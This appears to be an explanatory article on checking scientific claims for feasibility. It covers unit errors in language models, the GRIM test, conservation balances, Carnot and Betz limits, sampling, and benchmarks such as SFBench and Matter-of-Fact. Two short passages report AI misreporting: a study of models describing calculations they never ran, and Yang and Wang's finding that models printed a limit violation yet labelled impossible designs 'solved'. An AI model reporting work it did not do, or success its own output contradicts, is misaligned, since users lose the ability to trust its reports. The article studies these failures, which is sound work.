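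*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems on 3,600 simple problems and on versions that restated the quantities in equivalent ways, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres or 1/2 for 0.5. At first all five seemed to do very badly when the problems used scientific notation, but most of the apparent drop came from the grading program, which could not read an answer written as 8.23 × 10³.

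After correcting for this, Atta-Duncan still found one severe failure. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of 1,000 problems in their original units and 69.9% after conversion to smaller units. In 265 cases its answer was wrong by an exact power of ten. The three Qwen models did no worse after conversion, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.6 percentage points, so the defect is specific to certain models. All five models are open and ran with reasoning turned off or set low.

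Atta-Duncan tested whether asking the same question in several notations and looking for disagreement would catch such errors. On 120 problems, this method detected errors no better than rewording the question did. It also raised many more false alarms, because a model may give a wrong answer when a problem is written with a fraction but get it right otherwise.

There is some evidence about what goes wrong inside small models. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on the sign of

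log(*r*₁/*r*₂) + log(*s*₁/*s*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, this is 1.96 − 2.00 = −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the result was far from zero and much less so when it was close.

If a model first converted both lengths to one unit, the converted lengths should predict its preference. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, they explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Changing the model's internal state along these cues also shifted its answers. This method works well enough for lengths that differ greatly, but it would fail on a claim that only just exceeds a physical limit.

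Larger models also sometimes make mistakes when a unit changes halfway through a problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution in which one quantity had switched units. In one problem, a man's total jogging time appeared as 14,400 seconds, although the question asked for hours. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on average, by 8 for GPT 5.2 and by 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 100 problems per test, only the much larger drops of two weaker models were statistically distinguishable from chance. Some answers counted as wrong may also have been correct, since many questions asked "how long" without specifying a unit.

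This is easy to fix with software such as Pint, a Python library that attaches a unit to every number, converts atmospheres to pascals before adding pressures, and returns an error if asked to add metres to seconds. The model then only has to copy each number with the right unit, and a person can check the copy against the original sentence.

### Means that cannot exist

Arithmetic can show that a result is impossible even when the units are right and no physical law applies. Suppose 20 people each rate a film with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper reports a mean of 3.27. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A total of 65 gives 3.25 and a total of 66 gives 3.30, so no set of ratings can give 3.27.

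This is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". A mean of *n* whole numbers is possible only if some whole number divided by *n* rounds to the reported value. For means reported to two decimal places, the test is useful only with samples of fewer than 100 people. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 are possible, so a mean with random wrong decimals would fail 80% of the time. With 90 people, it would fail only 10% of the time. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a mean is right, rather than wrong with random decimals, by 5 for 20 people and by about 1.1 for 90.

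Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, applied it to 260 articles from leading psychology journals. It could check the means reported in only 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received 9 sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. The test flagged about half of the articles it could check, but that share doesn't measure the test's accuracy or imply fraud, since a misprint can also produce an impossible mean.

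The test depends on the number of answers averaged, which may differ from the number of people. If each of the 20 people answered three questions and the paper averaged all 60 answers, the mean only has to be a multiple of 1/60, and 196/60 rounds to 3.27. If there was one question and five people skipped it, the mean could be 49/15, which also rounds to 3.27. A checker that flags the mean should therefore print the assumed number of answers.

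A language model reading a paper must also detect when a calculation is needed. Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted wrong sums into partial solutions and asked models to complete the solutions. Given "42 + 14 = 54", GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar error a typo and corrected it. The wrong sums lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, but by 56 for the small Gemma 3 4B, 7 for GPT 5.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

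A checker should run the calculation in a separate program and keep the output, because a model's statement that it has done the sum isn't enough. Ran and colleagues found ten records in which a model described a calculation it had never run. All ten came from smaller models, and the search would have missed subtler cases.

### The black plastic spatula

In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, some of which contain recycled electronics. Megan Liu and her co-authors estimated that kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, an intake the agency considers unlikely to cause harm. For a 60-kilogram adult, the paper gave the limit as 42,000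 nanograms a day, close to the estimated exposure. News outlets told readers to throw away their spatulas.

But 60 × 7,000 is 420,000, so the exposure was about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out the mistake, and the authors published a correction that December. They gave both figures and replaced the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one that it is an order of magnitude lower. They also said the error did not affect their overall conclusion. That is defensible for the presence of the chemicals, since the measurements didn't depend on the multiplication, but harder to defend for the alarm about spatulas, which relied on the miscalculated dose.

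A dimensional check would have missed the error in the original figure, because nanograms per kilogram per day times kilograms does give nanograms per day. Trusting the source didn't catch it either, since the paper had been through peer review. Relying on how often the warning was repeated also failed, because the articles that repeated it all used the same calculation.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that OpenAI's o1 found the mistake when he asked it to check the paper's mathematics. The test was easy in one respect, because he already knew the paper contained a mistake. The result helped inspire the Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers use language models to search published papers for errors. *Nature* reported in March 2025 that the project had analysed about 500 papers, and that its system was wrong about an error roughly 10% of the time.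 A second venture, YesNoError, had analysed more than 37,000 papers. Nicholas Brown checked 40 that it had flagged and found 14 false alarms, including one that said a figure was missing when it was in the paper. He also thought that most of the problems it had found were with the writing.

More systematic tests have found very different rates of false alarms. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, contains 83 papers with 91 known errors that led to corrections or retractions. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so at most 94% of its reports were false alarms. Later in 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of its reports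 and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms.

These percentages are the share of reports that were wrong, not the share of sound papers that were wrongly flagged, and they depend heavily on what counts as an error. Models have also improved since. Still, a journal that ran such a tool on thousands of papers would have to sort through many mistaken reports. Reports of arithmetic errors are the quickest to check, provided the tool shows the calculation. Anyone can see in a few seconds whether 60 × 7,000 is 42,000, while an expert may need several hours to assess an objection to a study's choice of method.

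## Checking conservation and physical limits

Checking conservation is harder than multiplying a dose by a body weight, which uses only numbers given in the claim. To check conservation, the checker has to count everything that crosses the system boundary, including things not mentioned in the claim, such as the air around a machine.

### One equation for every balance

For any quantity that adds up, over any period,

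in − out + generated = stored

where "stored" means the increase inside the boundary. If a tap adds 10 litres a minute to a bath and the drain removes 4, the bath stores 6. Conservation means that the "generated" term is always zero.

| Quantity | Generated inside the boundary | What a checker easily forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | None | Air that the process takes in |
| Atoms of each element | None, unless nuclei change | Material from the container or electrodes |
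| Electric charge | None | A second path to the ground |
| Energy | None | Heat from the surroundings |
| One substance, such as carbon dioxide | Any amount, positive or negative | Reactions that create or destroy it |
| Entropy | Zero or more, never less | Heat that leaves the machine |

The safety switch in a household fuse box applies this check to electric charge. It compares the current going out to an appliance with the current coming back, and cuts the power if they differ by more than about 0.03 amperes, because the missing charge must be leaving some other way, possibly through a person.

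The entropy row also expresses the second law as a balance. A machine running steadily must release at least as much entropy as it takes in, which sets the minimum energy needed for many tasks.

### Atoms as linear equations

Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without creating or destroying any, so each element gives one equation. Octane, C₈H₁₈, is a reasonable stand-in for petrol. When it burns completely,

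C₈H₁₈ + *a* O₂ → *b* CO₂ + *c* H₂O

and the unknown amounts have to satisfy:

- **Carbon:** 8 = *b*
- **Hydrogen:** 18 = 2*c*
- **Oxygen:** 2*a* = 2*b* + *c*

The solution is *b* = 8, *c* = 9 and *a* = 12.5.

A program can check any reaction this way by building a matrix *A*, with a row for each element and a column for each substance, and a list *x* of how much each substance increases or decreases. The program adds another row for charge. The reaction balances if *Ax* = 0. For example, Cu + Ag⁺ → Cu²⁺ + Ag has one copper and one silver atom on each side, but a charge of +1 on the left and +2 on the right. Balancing the charge requires two silver ions for every copper atom.

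Sometimes the equations allow no change at all. If a device supposedly makes methane from water alone, methane is the only substance listed that contains carbon, so its amount can't increase. But an engine that also produces carbon monoxide has four unknown amounts and only three equations, so the balance gives a range for each gas instead of a single figure.

Multiplying the amounts for octane by the mass of each molecule gives the full account for one kilogram of fuel:

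| In | Out |
|---|---|
| 1.00 kg of petrol | 3.08 kg of carbon dioxide |
| 3.50 kg of oxygen from the air | 1.42 kg of water |
| **4.50 kg in total** | **4.50 kg in total** |

Without the oxygen row, the check would wrongly reject the 3.08 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The carbon equation still gives an upper limit. Even a kilogram of pure carbon yields only 3.67 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a claim that a kilogram of fuel produces 4 kilograms is false whatever the fuel contains.

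A claim can conserve atoms and still violate conservation of energy. Physics Today's *PBS reports then deletes fake energy news* describes a segment that the American broadcaster PBS ran on Petros Zografos, a physicist in Athens who hoped to solve the world's energy crisis by splitting water. The atoms balance when water is split into hydrogen and oxygen, and again when the hydrogen is burned. But splitting a mole of water (18 grams) takes 286 kilojoules, and burning the hydrogen releases the same amount, so a process that starts and ends with water yields no net energy. PBS later removed a separate online copy of the segment, but anyone who trusted the broadcaster would already have accepted the claim.

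### The Carnot limit

An engine takes in heat *Q*ₕ at temperature *T*ₕ, does work *W*, and releases heat *Q*꜀ at a lower temperature *T*꜀. The energy balance gives *W* = *Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀. Heat carries entropy equal to its amount divided by its absolute temperature, so the entropy balance requires *Q*꜀/*T*꜀ to be at least *Q*ₕ/*T*ₕ. Combining the two gives the Carnot limit, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot:

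*W*/*Q*ₕ ≤ 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

Suppose a company claims to turn 15% of a data centre's waste heat, at 50 °C, into electricity. In surroundings at 25 °C, a heat engine can convert at most 7.7% of that heat. Cooling the engine with river water at 5 °C raises the limit to 13.9%, which is still too low. The claim could be true in winter air at −10 °C, where the limit is 18.6%. It could also be true if the device isn't a heat engine. The limit doesn't apply to a fuel cell, for instance, because it makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction.

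The same reasoning applies in reverse to a refrigerator or heat pump. Moving heat *Q* from *T*꜀ to *T*ₕ takes at least *Q*(*T*ₕ − *T*꜀)/*T*꜀ of work, which is small when the two temperatures are close.

### A thousand litres a day on 300 watts

Suppose an advertisement claims that a machine extracts 1,000 litres of water a day from air at 25 °C, using 300 watts of electricity. At 50% humidity, each cubic metre of air holds about 11.5 grams of water, so the machine needs at least one cubic metre of air a second. The mass balance is no reason to reject the claim.

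The energy balance is easier to get wrong. Condensing 1,000 litres of water a day releases an average of 28 kilowatts, as much as evaporating it takes. The vapour carries that energy in, and the machine has to remove it, not supply it. In total, 28 kilowatts enter with the vapour and 0.3 as electricity, and 28.3 leave as heat. A checker who misses this could wrongly conclude that the machine has about a hundredth of the power it needs. Unlike Atoco's heat-driven harvesters, this machine could use a heat pump.

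The second law sets the real minimum. One ideal process has three steps:

1. Separate the vapour from the air at its own partial pressure, which is the relative humidity (*RH*) times the pressure at which vapour starts to condense. An ideal membrane could do this without using any work.
2. Compress the vapour slowly, at constant temperature, until it reaches the condensing pressure. This takes work of *RT* ln(1/*RH*) per mole, where *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature.
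3. Let the vapour condense at the temperature of the surrounding air, which takes no further work.

The minimum is therefore *RT* ln(1/*RH*) per mole of water. At 25 °C it gives:

| Relative humidity | Minimum work per litre | Average power for 1,000 litres a day | Verdict on 300 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 222 kJ | 2.6 kW | Impossible |
| 50% | 95 kJ | 1.1 kW | Impossible |
| 83% | 26 kJ | 0.30 kW | At the limit |
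| 90% | 14.5 kJ | 0.17 kW | Not ruled out |

The Carnot limit is an independent check on the table. Air at 25 °C and 50% humidity starts to form dew at 13.9 °C, so a machine that chills the air has to move 28 kilowatts of heat up across a gap of 11.1 degrees. That takes at least 1.1 kilowatts of power. At 90% humidity the gap is only 1.8 degrees, and the minimum is 0.17 kilowatts. Both minimums are the same as before.

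If the advertisement doesn't state the humidity, the checker should report that the claim is possible only at humidity above about 83%. If it mentions a desert afternoon, the checker can reject the claim. *Atmospheric water harvesting*, from Purdue University, reports that the minimum energy required by any method ranges from zero in saturated air to, in air below 10% humidity, more than 250 times the minimum for desalinating seawater.

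The formula also assumes that the machine takes only a tiny share of the water from each cubic metre of air. Rao, Fix and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamic limits of atmospheric water harvesting*, derive the minimum for the limit where that share approaches zero. Taking a larger share requires more work because the remaining vapour gets thinner. Swanson (2023), in *The minimum work requirements for atmospheric water harvesting*, found that idealized membrane, desiccant and condenser machines have substantially the same efficiency when they remove the same share.

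Checking humidity and airflow together can decide a claim that the table leaves open. Suppose the advertisement specifies 90% humidity but adds that the machine takes in one cubic metre of air a second. The machine must then capture 56% of the vapour, and the minimum power rises to about 0.73 kilowatts. The claim passes each check separately but fails the combined check.

Even without that detail, "not ruled out" is weak support for the claim. A 300-watt heat pump could move 28 kilowatts across a temperature difference of only 3.1 degrees. Condensation at 90% humidity uses 1.8 of those degrees, which leaves 1.3 to drive the heat through every metal surface in the machine and no power for the fan. *Pathways to Energy‐efficient Water Production from the Atmosphere* (Feng, Wang and Ge, 2022) found that existing harvesters that use absorbent materials consume 10 to 100 times the thermodynamic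 minimum energy, or more. The right verdict at 90% humidity is "infeasible with present technology".

### When heat or the sky does the work

A machine can use even less electricity if another source supplies the energy. In *Atmospheric Water Harvesting* (2025), an interview published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Atoco's Magnus Bach said that the company's off-grid machines could produce up to 1,000 litres a day without electricity. They would run on the temperature difference between a warm and a cool source, which could be as small as 7 °C.

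This looks like perpetual motion if the checker counts only electricity and leaves out heat. The minimum heat required is the minimum work divided by the Carnot factor, 1 − *T*₀/*T*ₕ, where *T*₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. Feng and colleagues use this relation for harvesters, and *High-yield atmospheric water capture via bioinspired material segregation* (2023) derives an equivalent one for distilling water from a salt solution.

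To produce 1,000 litres of water a day from air at 25 °C and 50% humidity, a heat source 7 degrees warmer than the air would have to supply at least 48 kilowatts, and a source at 50 °C at least 14 kilowatts. Both are small amounts of heat for a data centre. Atoco's demonstration machine uses well above these minimums. Based on figures reported by Ubergizmo, it needs about 5.8 megajoules of heat per litre, or 67 kilowatts for the same daily output.

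The minimum work applies when the heat of condensation goes into the surrounding air, but a surface facing a clear night sky also radiates heat into space, which is far colder. The surface can cool below the dew point without any power, so neither 300 watts nor zero is impossible at 50% humidity, but its area limits how much water it can collect.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of the Dew-Harvesting Technology*, calculated that a perfectly black surface in saturated air can collect at most about 60 grams of dew per square metre per hour. At 20 °C and 40% humidity, a black surface collects nothing, but a near-ideal surface, which radiates only at the wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere, could collect 13 grams. Collecting 1,000 litres in a ten-hour night would take about 1,700 square metres at the upper bound, or 7,700 square metres of the near-ideal surface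 in the drier air. The roof of a shipping container could collect at most 9 litres a night.

Cold ground can also take up the heat. WaterSeer, a device promoted in an earlier wave of publicity, was meant to condense water in a chamber two metres down. Kroenlein, an expert quoted in Popular Science's *This device may pull water out of thin air*, pointed out that ground at that depth is colder than the air for only about half the day. Kroenlein agreed with critics that immense amounts of air would have to pass through the chamber but rejected some of their other objections, so critics who call a claim physically impossible also need to do the balance properly.

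### Wind turbines and the Betz limit

A wind turbine takes energy from air by slowing it down, but if it stopped the air completely, no more could get through. Suppose the wind arrives at speed *v* and leaves at *xv*. The momentum balance shows that it crosses the rotor at the average of these speeds, (1 + *x*)*v*/2, and each kilogram gives up ½*v*²(1 − *x*²) of energy. As a share of the energy in the wind that would cross the same area with no turbine there, the power is

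½(1 + *x*)(1 − *x*²)

This is largest when *x* is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%. Engineers call this maximum the Betz limit, after the German physicist Albert Betz.

Suppose someone claims that a rotor 2 metres across produces 180 watts in a 5-metre-per-second wind. The wind crossing that area carries about 236 watts, so an energy balance alone would not rule out the claim. But the output exceeds the Betz limit of 140 watts, so the claim is impossible for a bare rotor in a steady wind.

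Both conditions matter. A funnel-shaped duct can draw in air from a wider area, so the checker should count the duct's area, not just the rotor's. If 5 metres per second is a yearly average, the claim may be fine, because wind energy rises with the cube of the speed and windy hours add far more energy than calm hours take away. With a typical spread of speeds, the average energy is about 1.9 times what a steady wind at the same average speed would carry, which raises the limit to roughly 267 watts.

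### The sampling theorem

Some limits concern information instead of energy. A digital sensor records a signal as a series of separate measurements, called samples. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the signal completely if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate. If signals contain higher frequencies, different ones can produce identical samples.

Suppose a wristband measures movement 50 times a second, and its maker claims it can detect a 40-hertz tremor. At sample number *n*, a 40-hertz wave has the value cos(2π × 40*n*/50). Since 40/50 is 1 − 10/50, and whole turns don't change a cosine, this equals cos(2π × 10*n*/50). The samples are the same as those of a 10-hertz wave, so no software can distinguish the two from the samples alone.

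The words "from the samples alone" limit the scope. If a filter has already removed everything below 25 hertz, the 10-hertz explanation is ruled out and the band can identify the tremor. A checker therefore has to find out what other information the device has about the signal before rejecting the claim.

### Breaking a bound or beating a record

A strict bound follows from a law and stated conditions, so a claim that breaks it is false unless the checker has made a mistake about the law or the conditions. A record is only the best performance anyone has achieved so far. Someone who learns that a claim breaks a bound should look for a calculation error or a forgotten input, but if the claim only beats a record, they should ask for measurements.

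*Green Aerogels for Atmospheric Water Harvesting* reports that machines that collect water by chilling air use 3 to 7 kilowatt-hours per litre if they are older or small, and under 2 if they are recent and conditions are favourable. The physical minimum at 25 °C and 50% humidity is about 0.026 kilowatt-hours per litre. A claim of 0.1 would therefore be startling but possible, while the 300-watt machine's 0.007 would be impossible because it is below the minimum.

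A limit's name may not show that it applies only to some methods. Researchers call the 2.4 megajoules needed to evaporate a litre of water the "thermal limit", but it applies only to methods that evaporate the water. *High-efficiency atmospheric water harvesting enabled by ultrasonic extraction* (2025) describes a device that uses a vibrating actuator to shake water out of a soaked gel, and notes that its efficiency can exceed 100% when measured against this limit. Shuvo, Flores-Hernandez and Smith (2026) discuss the same possibility in *Breaking the thermal limit of atmospheric water harvesting technologies*. Heat-driven machines can also exceed 100% if they reuse their heat, and Feng and colleagues calculate an ideal figure above 250% in moderately humid air.

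*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems for models that read both text and images, uses another model to judge whether a final answer breaks a physical law. An answer that does loses 10% of the score. The examples of violations include heat engines that exceed the Carnot limit, which is a strict bound, and "efficiencies greater than 1.0". An efficiency above 1.0 is a violation only if it is defined as useful output divided by total input. Applied literally, the efficiency rule would reject the ultrasonic device and every working heat pump.

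*PhysDox* (2026), a benchmark of plans for experiments with body sensors, separates designs that are "physically possible" but poorly engineered from those with a fatal violation. This is better than pass or fail. But the fatal category covers hardware, clinical and safety conditions as well as physical laws, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a better sensor would solve the problem.

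Bach said in an interview that a ton of Atoco's material could produce up to 20 tons of water a day. The material can't release more water than it has taken up, so its daily yield is the amount it holds times the number of times it fills and empties each day. Rao and colleagues list a maximum of 0.45 kilograms of water per kilogram for MOF-303, the material Yaghi's university group tested in Death Valley. At that capacity, 20 tons would take 44 cycles a day, or one every 32 minutes. According to Shuvo and colleagues, heat-driven prototypes need 20 to 100 minutes just to release their water.

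The figure breaks no physical law, since a newer material might hold more water or work faster. But it is 30 times the 0.66 litres per kilogram that Ubergizmo reports for the group's latest sun-heated design in the laboratory. The comparison is a little unfair to Atoco because steady waste heat allows more cycles than sunlight does. A useful report would include both findings, that the claim breaks no strict limit and that the claimed yield is far above those in published tests.

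### Models that calculate a limit and then ignore it

A model can calculate a hard limit correctly and still accept a claim that violates it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models on steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. Two independent programs calculated each limit, and the researchers set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it. The models had to calculate several engineering quantities and label the whole problem "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, they had to give only the limit.

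| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Sound designs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |

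Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, although their median errors in calculating the limit were at most 0.014%. Poor arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the worst results. For 27 of the 74 impossible designs they accepted, the reply stated or printed the violation but still reported "solved". For another 29, the answer fitted an altered design, often one with a stronger beam at the middle support.

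The original wording did not state the strength at that support, which makes the models' errors more understandable. But when the researchers stated it, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of those replies it stated that the load was too high.

Asking a narrower question worked much better. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when asked for a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Gemini, asked the same narrow question, rejected all of the 20 impossible beams it was given. Neither model flagged a sound design as impossible.

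Other remedies were less reliable. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. With the tool, the model still accepted 28 impossible designs, and in 22 of those cases its own code had printed a limit below the stated value. Heavy penalties for wrong answers helped both older Opus models with disks but led Claude Haiku 5.5 to flag 16 of 20 valid beam designs. Having a program compare the claimed value with the calculated limit is safer than trusting the model's label.

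The program also has to allow for rounding. Yang and Wang found that every beam load up to 3% over the limit in their main test could be possible if the printed dimensions and strengths had been rounded. Before calling a small excess a violation, a checker should vary each printed number within its rounding and see whether the excess remains.

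## Judging feasibility when no single law decides

Few claims about new materials have a limit as simple to calculate as the load at which a steel beam collapses. One claim in *SFBench* is that someone has made alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with a crystal structure called A15, and that these alloys superconduct (carry current without resistance) at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. No conservation law rules this out, and a compound of niobium and tin with the same structure superconducts at 18 kelvin.

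The claim still has the lowest possible score in SFBench. In a conventional superconductor, electrons travel in pairs with opposite spins, and a magnetic atom tends to break a pair by turning both spins the same way. The expert explains that iron, cobalt and nickel are all magnetic at such temperatures and could make up to 80% of the alloy.

This argument assumes that the atoms stay magnetic inside the alloy and that any superconductivity would be conventional. Those assumptions can fail. Iron selenide, for example, superconducts at about 8 kelvin even though half its atoms are iron. Magnetism therefore makes the claim improbable but not impossible. A checker needs expert judgment, a simulation or an experiment to say more.

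### Experts on a five-point scale

SFBench comes from SciFy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. SciFy aims to judge claims automatically by breaking them into parts that software can verify. It also helped fund *NSF-SciFy* (2025), a collection of claims from the US National Science Foundation's records of research grants.

Ten materials scientists wrote SFBench's 197 claims, which cover batteries, aerospace alloys, thin-film semiconductors and A15 superconductors. A score of 2 means the expert is 95% confident the claim is feasible, 0 means there is no strong argument either way, and −2 means the expert is 95% confident it is infeasible. Because the scale measures confidence, a claim that breaks a physical law and one that only contradicts long experience can both score −2.

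A second expert also scored each claim. SFBench measures their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when scores are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.56 at first and 0.74 after a review. If the scores are spread evenly over the scale, as they roughly are in SFBench, the typical gap between two experts' scores fell from about 1.3 levels to about 1.0.

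When the author and reviewer disagreed about whether a claim was feasible, the author read the reviewer's comments, reworded the claim and could change its score. The reviewer then scored it again, so the two scores were not independent. Clearer wording probably explains much of the improvement, but two experts who never saw each other's views would probably agree less often than 0.74 suggests.

SFBench also tested three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. Each newer model did better than the last, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. SFBench shows their kappa scores only as bars in a chart. The models' scores were very consistent across three runs, so asking the same question again would not have exposed most of their mistakes. All three are now well behind the best available models.

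One of the experts' worked examples in the prompt for these models shows how fragile such reasoning can be. It gives −2 to the claim that adding gallium makes an iron alloy harder to fracture. The explanation is that gallium melts at 29.8 °C, so it is liquid when the alloy is made, and that liquid gallium seeps between the grains of metal and weakens them. The score may be right, but a low melting point isn't enough to show that an additive weakens an alloy. Aluminium also melts far below the temperatures at which steel is made, yet steelmakers routinely add small amounts of it to remove oxygen and keep the grains of metal fine.

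The experts found infeasible claims easier to write than feasible ones. For an infeasible claim, they could raise the share of one element until the alloy turned brittle, then describe a use that needs a ductile metal. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to settle without an experiment. A model could therefore do fairly well on SFBench by tending to label unusual claims infeasible, but that would make it a poor checker of real discoveries.

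### Predicting results from earlier knowledge

Another SciFy dataset uses published results instead of expert scores. For *MATTER-OF-FACT*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) had a language model read 500 materials science papers and write pairs of claims, one true and one false, for a total of 8,400 claims. Each claim has a cut-off date, so a model may use only information from before the source paper appeared and must predict the result. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

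| What the model could use | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| The examples and earlier papers | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| The examples and a program it wrote to test the claim | 64% | 68% | 63% |
| The examples and papers of any date | 76% | 90% | 87% |
| The source paper | 71% | 96% | 100% |

No method that respected the cut-off date scored above 72%. The two stronger models did far better when they could search papers of any date, and almost perfectly when they had the source paper, though Jansen and colleagues tested Claude on only part of the set in that last condition. A materials scientist checked 100 claims against their source papers and agreed with 93% of the labels at first, then 99% after a second look. The labels are therefore mostly sound, and the hard part is predicting the result.

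Writing a program to test the claim made all three models slightly or considerably worse at judging feasibility. But this was a weak version of the method. The models had one attempt at each program, with no chance to fix errors, and the program had to finish within ten minutes, which few serious simulations of a material could do. The experiment shows that a quick script can mislead a model, but it provides little evidence about careful simulation.

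Even modest accuracy can save money on experiments. Suppose an automated research system generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. When o4-mini could search earlier papers, it accepted 60% of true claims and rejected 82% of false ones. At those rates, it would accept 6 true hypotheses and about 178 false ones, cutting the number of experiments by about 80%. But it would also reject 4 of the 10 true hypotheses, and about 97% of those it accepted would still be false, so its acceptance would be a reason to test a hypothesis but little reason to believe it.

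### Descriptions of experiments can mislead

Finding the source paper helps a lot, and *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) examined which part of it matters. The study tested five models on 615 claims from Matter-of-Fact. A language model had extracted up to ten short descriptions of experiments and up to five outcomes from each source paper. The five models judged each claim on its own, with the experiments, with the outcomes, or with both.

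| Model | Claim alone | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Descriptions of experiments without their outcomes made four of the five models worse at judging Matter-of-Fact claims, and sometimes half of the descriptions did more harm than all of them. A second dataset contains only claims that published work supports, so a model's accuracy there is the share of claims it calls feasible. Adding descriptions of experiments raised that share from 79% to 98% for GPT-4o and by 4 to 14 percentage points for the Gemini and Grok models, but left GPT-5.1 at 84%. The four models whose share rose are the same four that became worse on Matter-of-Fact. They seem to have treated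 the existence of a relevant experiment as a sign that it had succeeded.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes are more reliable evidence than experiments, and the table supports this. They also report that adding outcomes tends to give better results than a model's existing knowledge alone, but the evidence for that is weak here. Three models gained between 1 and 4 percentage points and two lost 1 or 2, but a correlation measure that accounts for both kinds of error fell for all five.

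Outcomes helped surprisingly little, given that o4-mini had reached 96% with the full source paper. All five models scored between 64% and 66%, and the summaries may have left out the figures needed to decide many of the claims. A spot check found the summaries mostly complete, but it covered only a sample.

The choice of claims also matters, because a claim can be false yet feasible. One such claim is that replacing some of the silicon in a lanthanum–ruthenium superconductor with germanium raises its critical temperature from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The experiment found no rise, although a rise of half a kelvin was physically possible. The label therefore reflects the experiment's result rather than the claim's feasibility, and reasoning from physical limits could not reveal that result.

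### From a sentence to a simulation

A simulation can provide evidence about a material that nobody has described in print. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PHYVER*, built a system that goes from a written claim to a quantum-mechanical calculation. One of their examples is the claim that an alloy of 20% aluminium and 80% zinc is solid at 870 kelvin and is a semiconductor with a band gap of about 0.3 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current, and a metal has none. PHYVER works as follows:

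1. A language model splits the claim into a material, conditions and properties. Here these are the alloy, 870 kelvin, and being a solid with the stated band gap.
2. A generative model that has learned from a large collection of crystals proposes a structure. It starts with two aluminium and eight zinc atoms in random positions and gradually moves them towards a plausible arrangement.
3. A machine-learned potential, which is a neural network that predicts the forces between atoms, relaxes the structure. The program moves the atoms to lower their energy, and repeatedly heats and cools the simulated material so that it doesn't get stuck in a poor arrangement.
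4. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method based on how densely electrons fill each region of space, gives the energy, the remaining forces and the gap.
5. A language model compares these results with the claim and gives a score from −2 to 2, with reasons.

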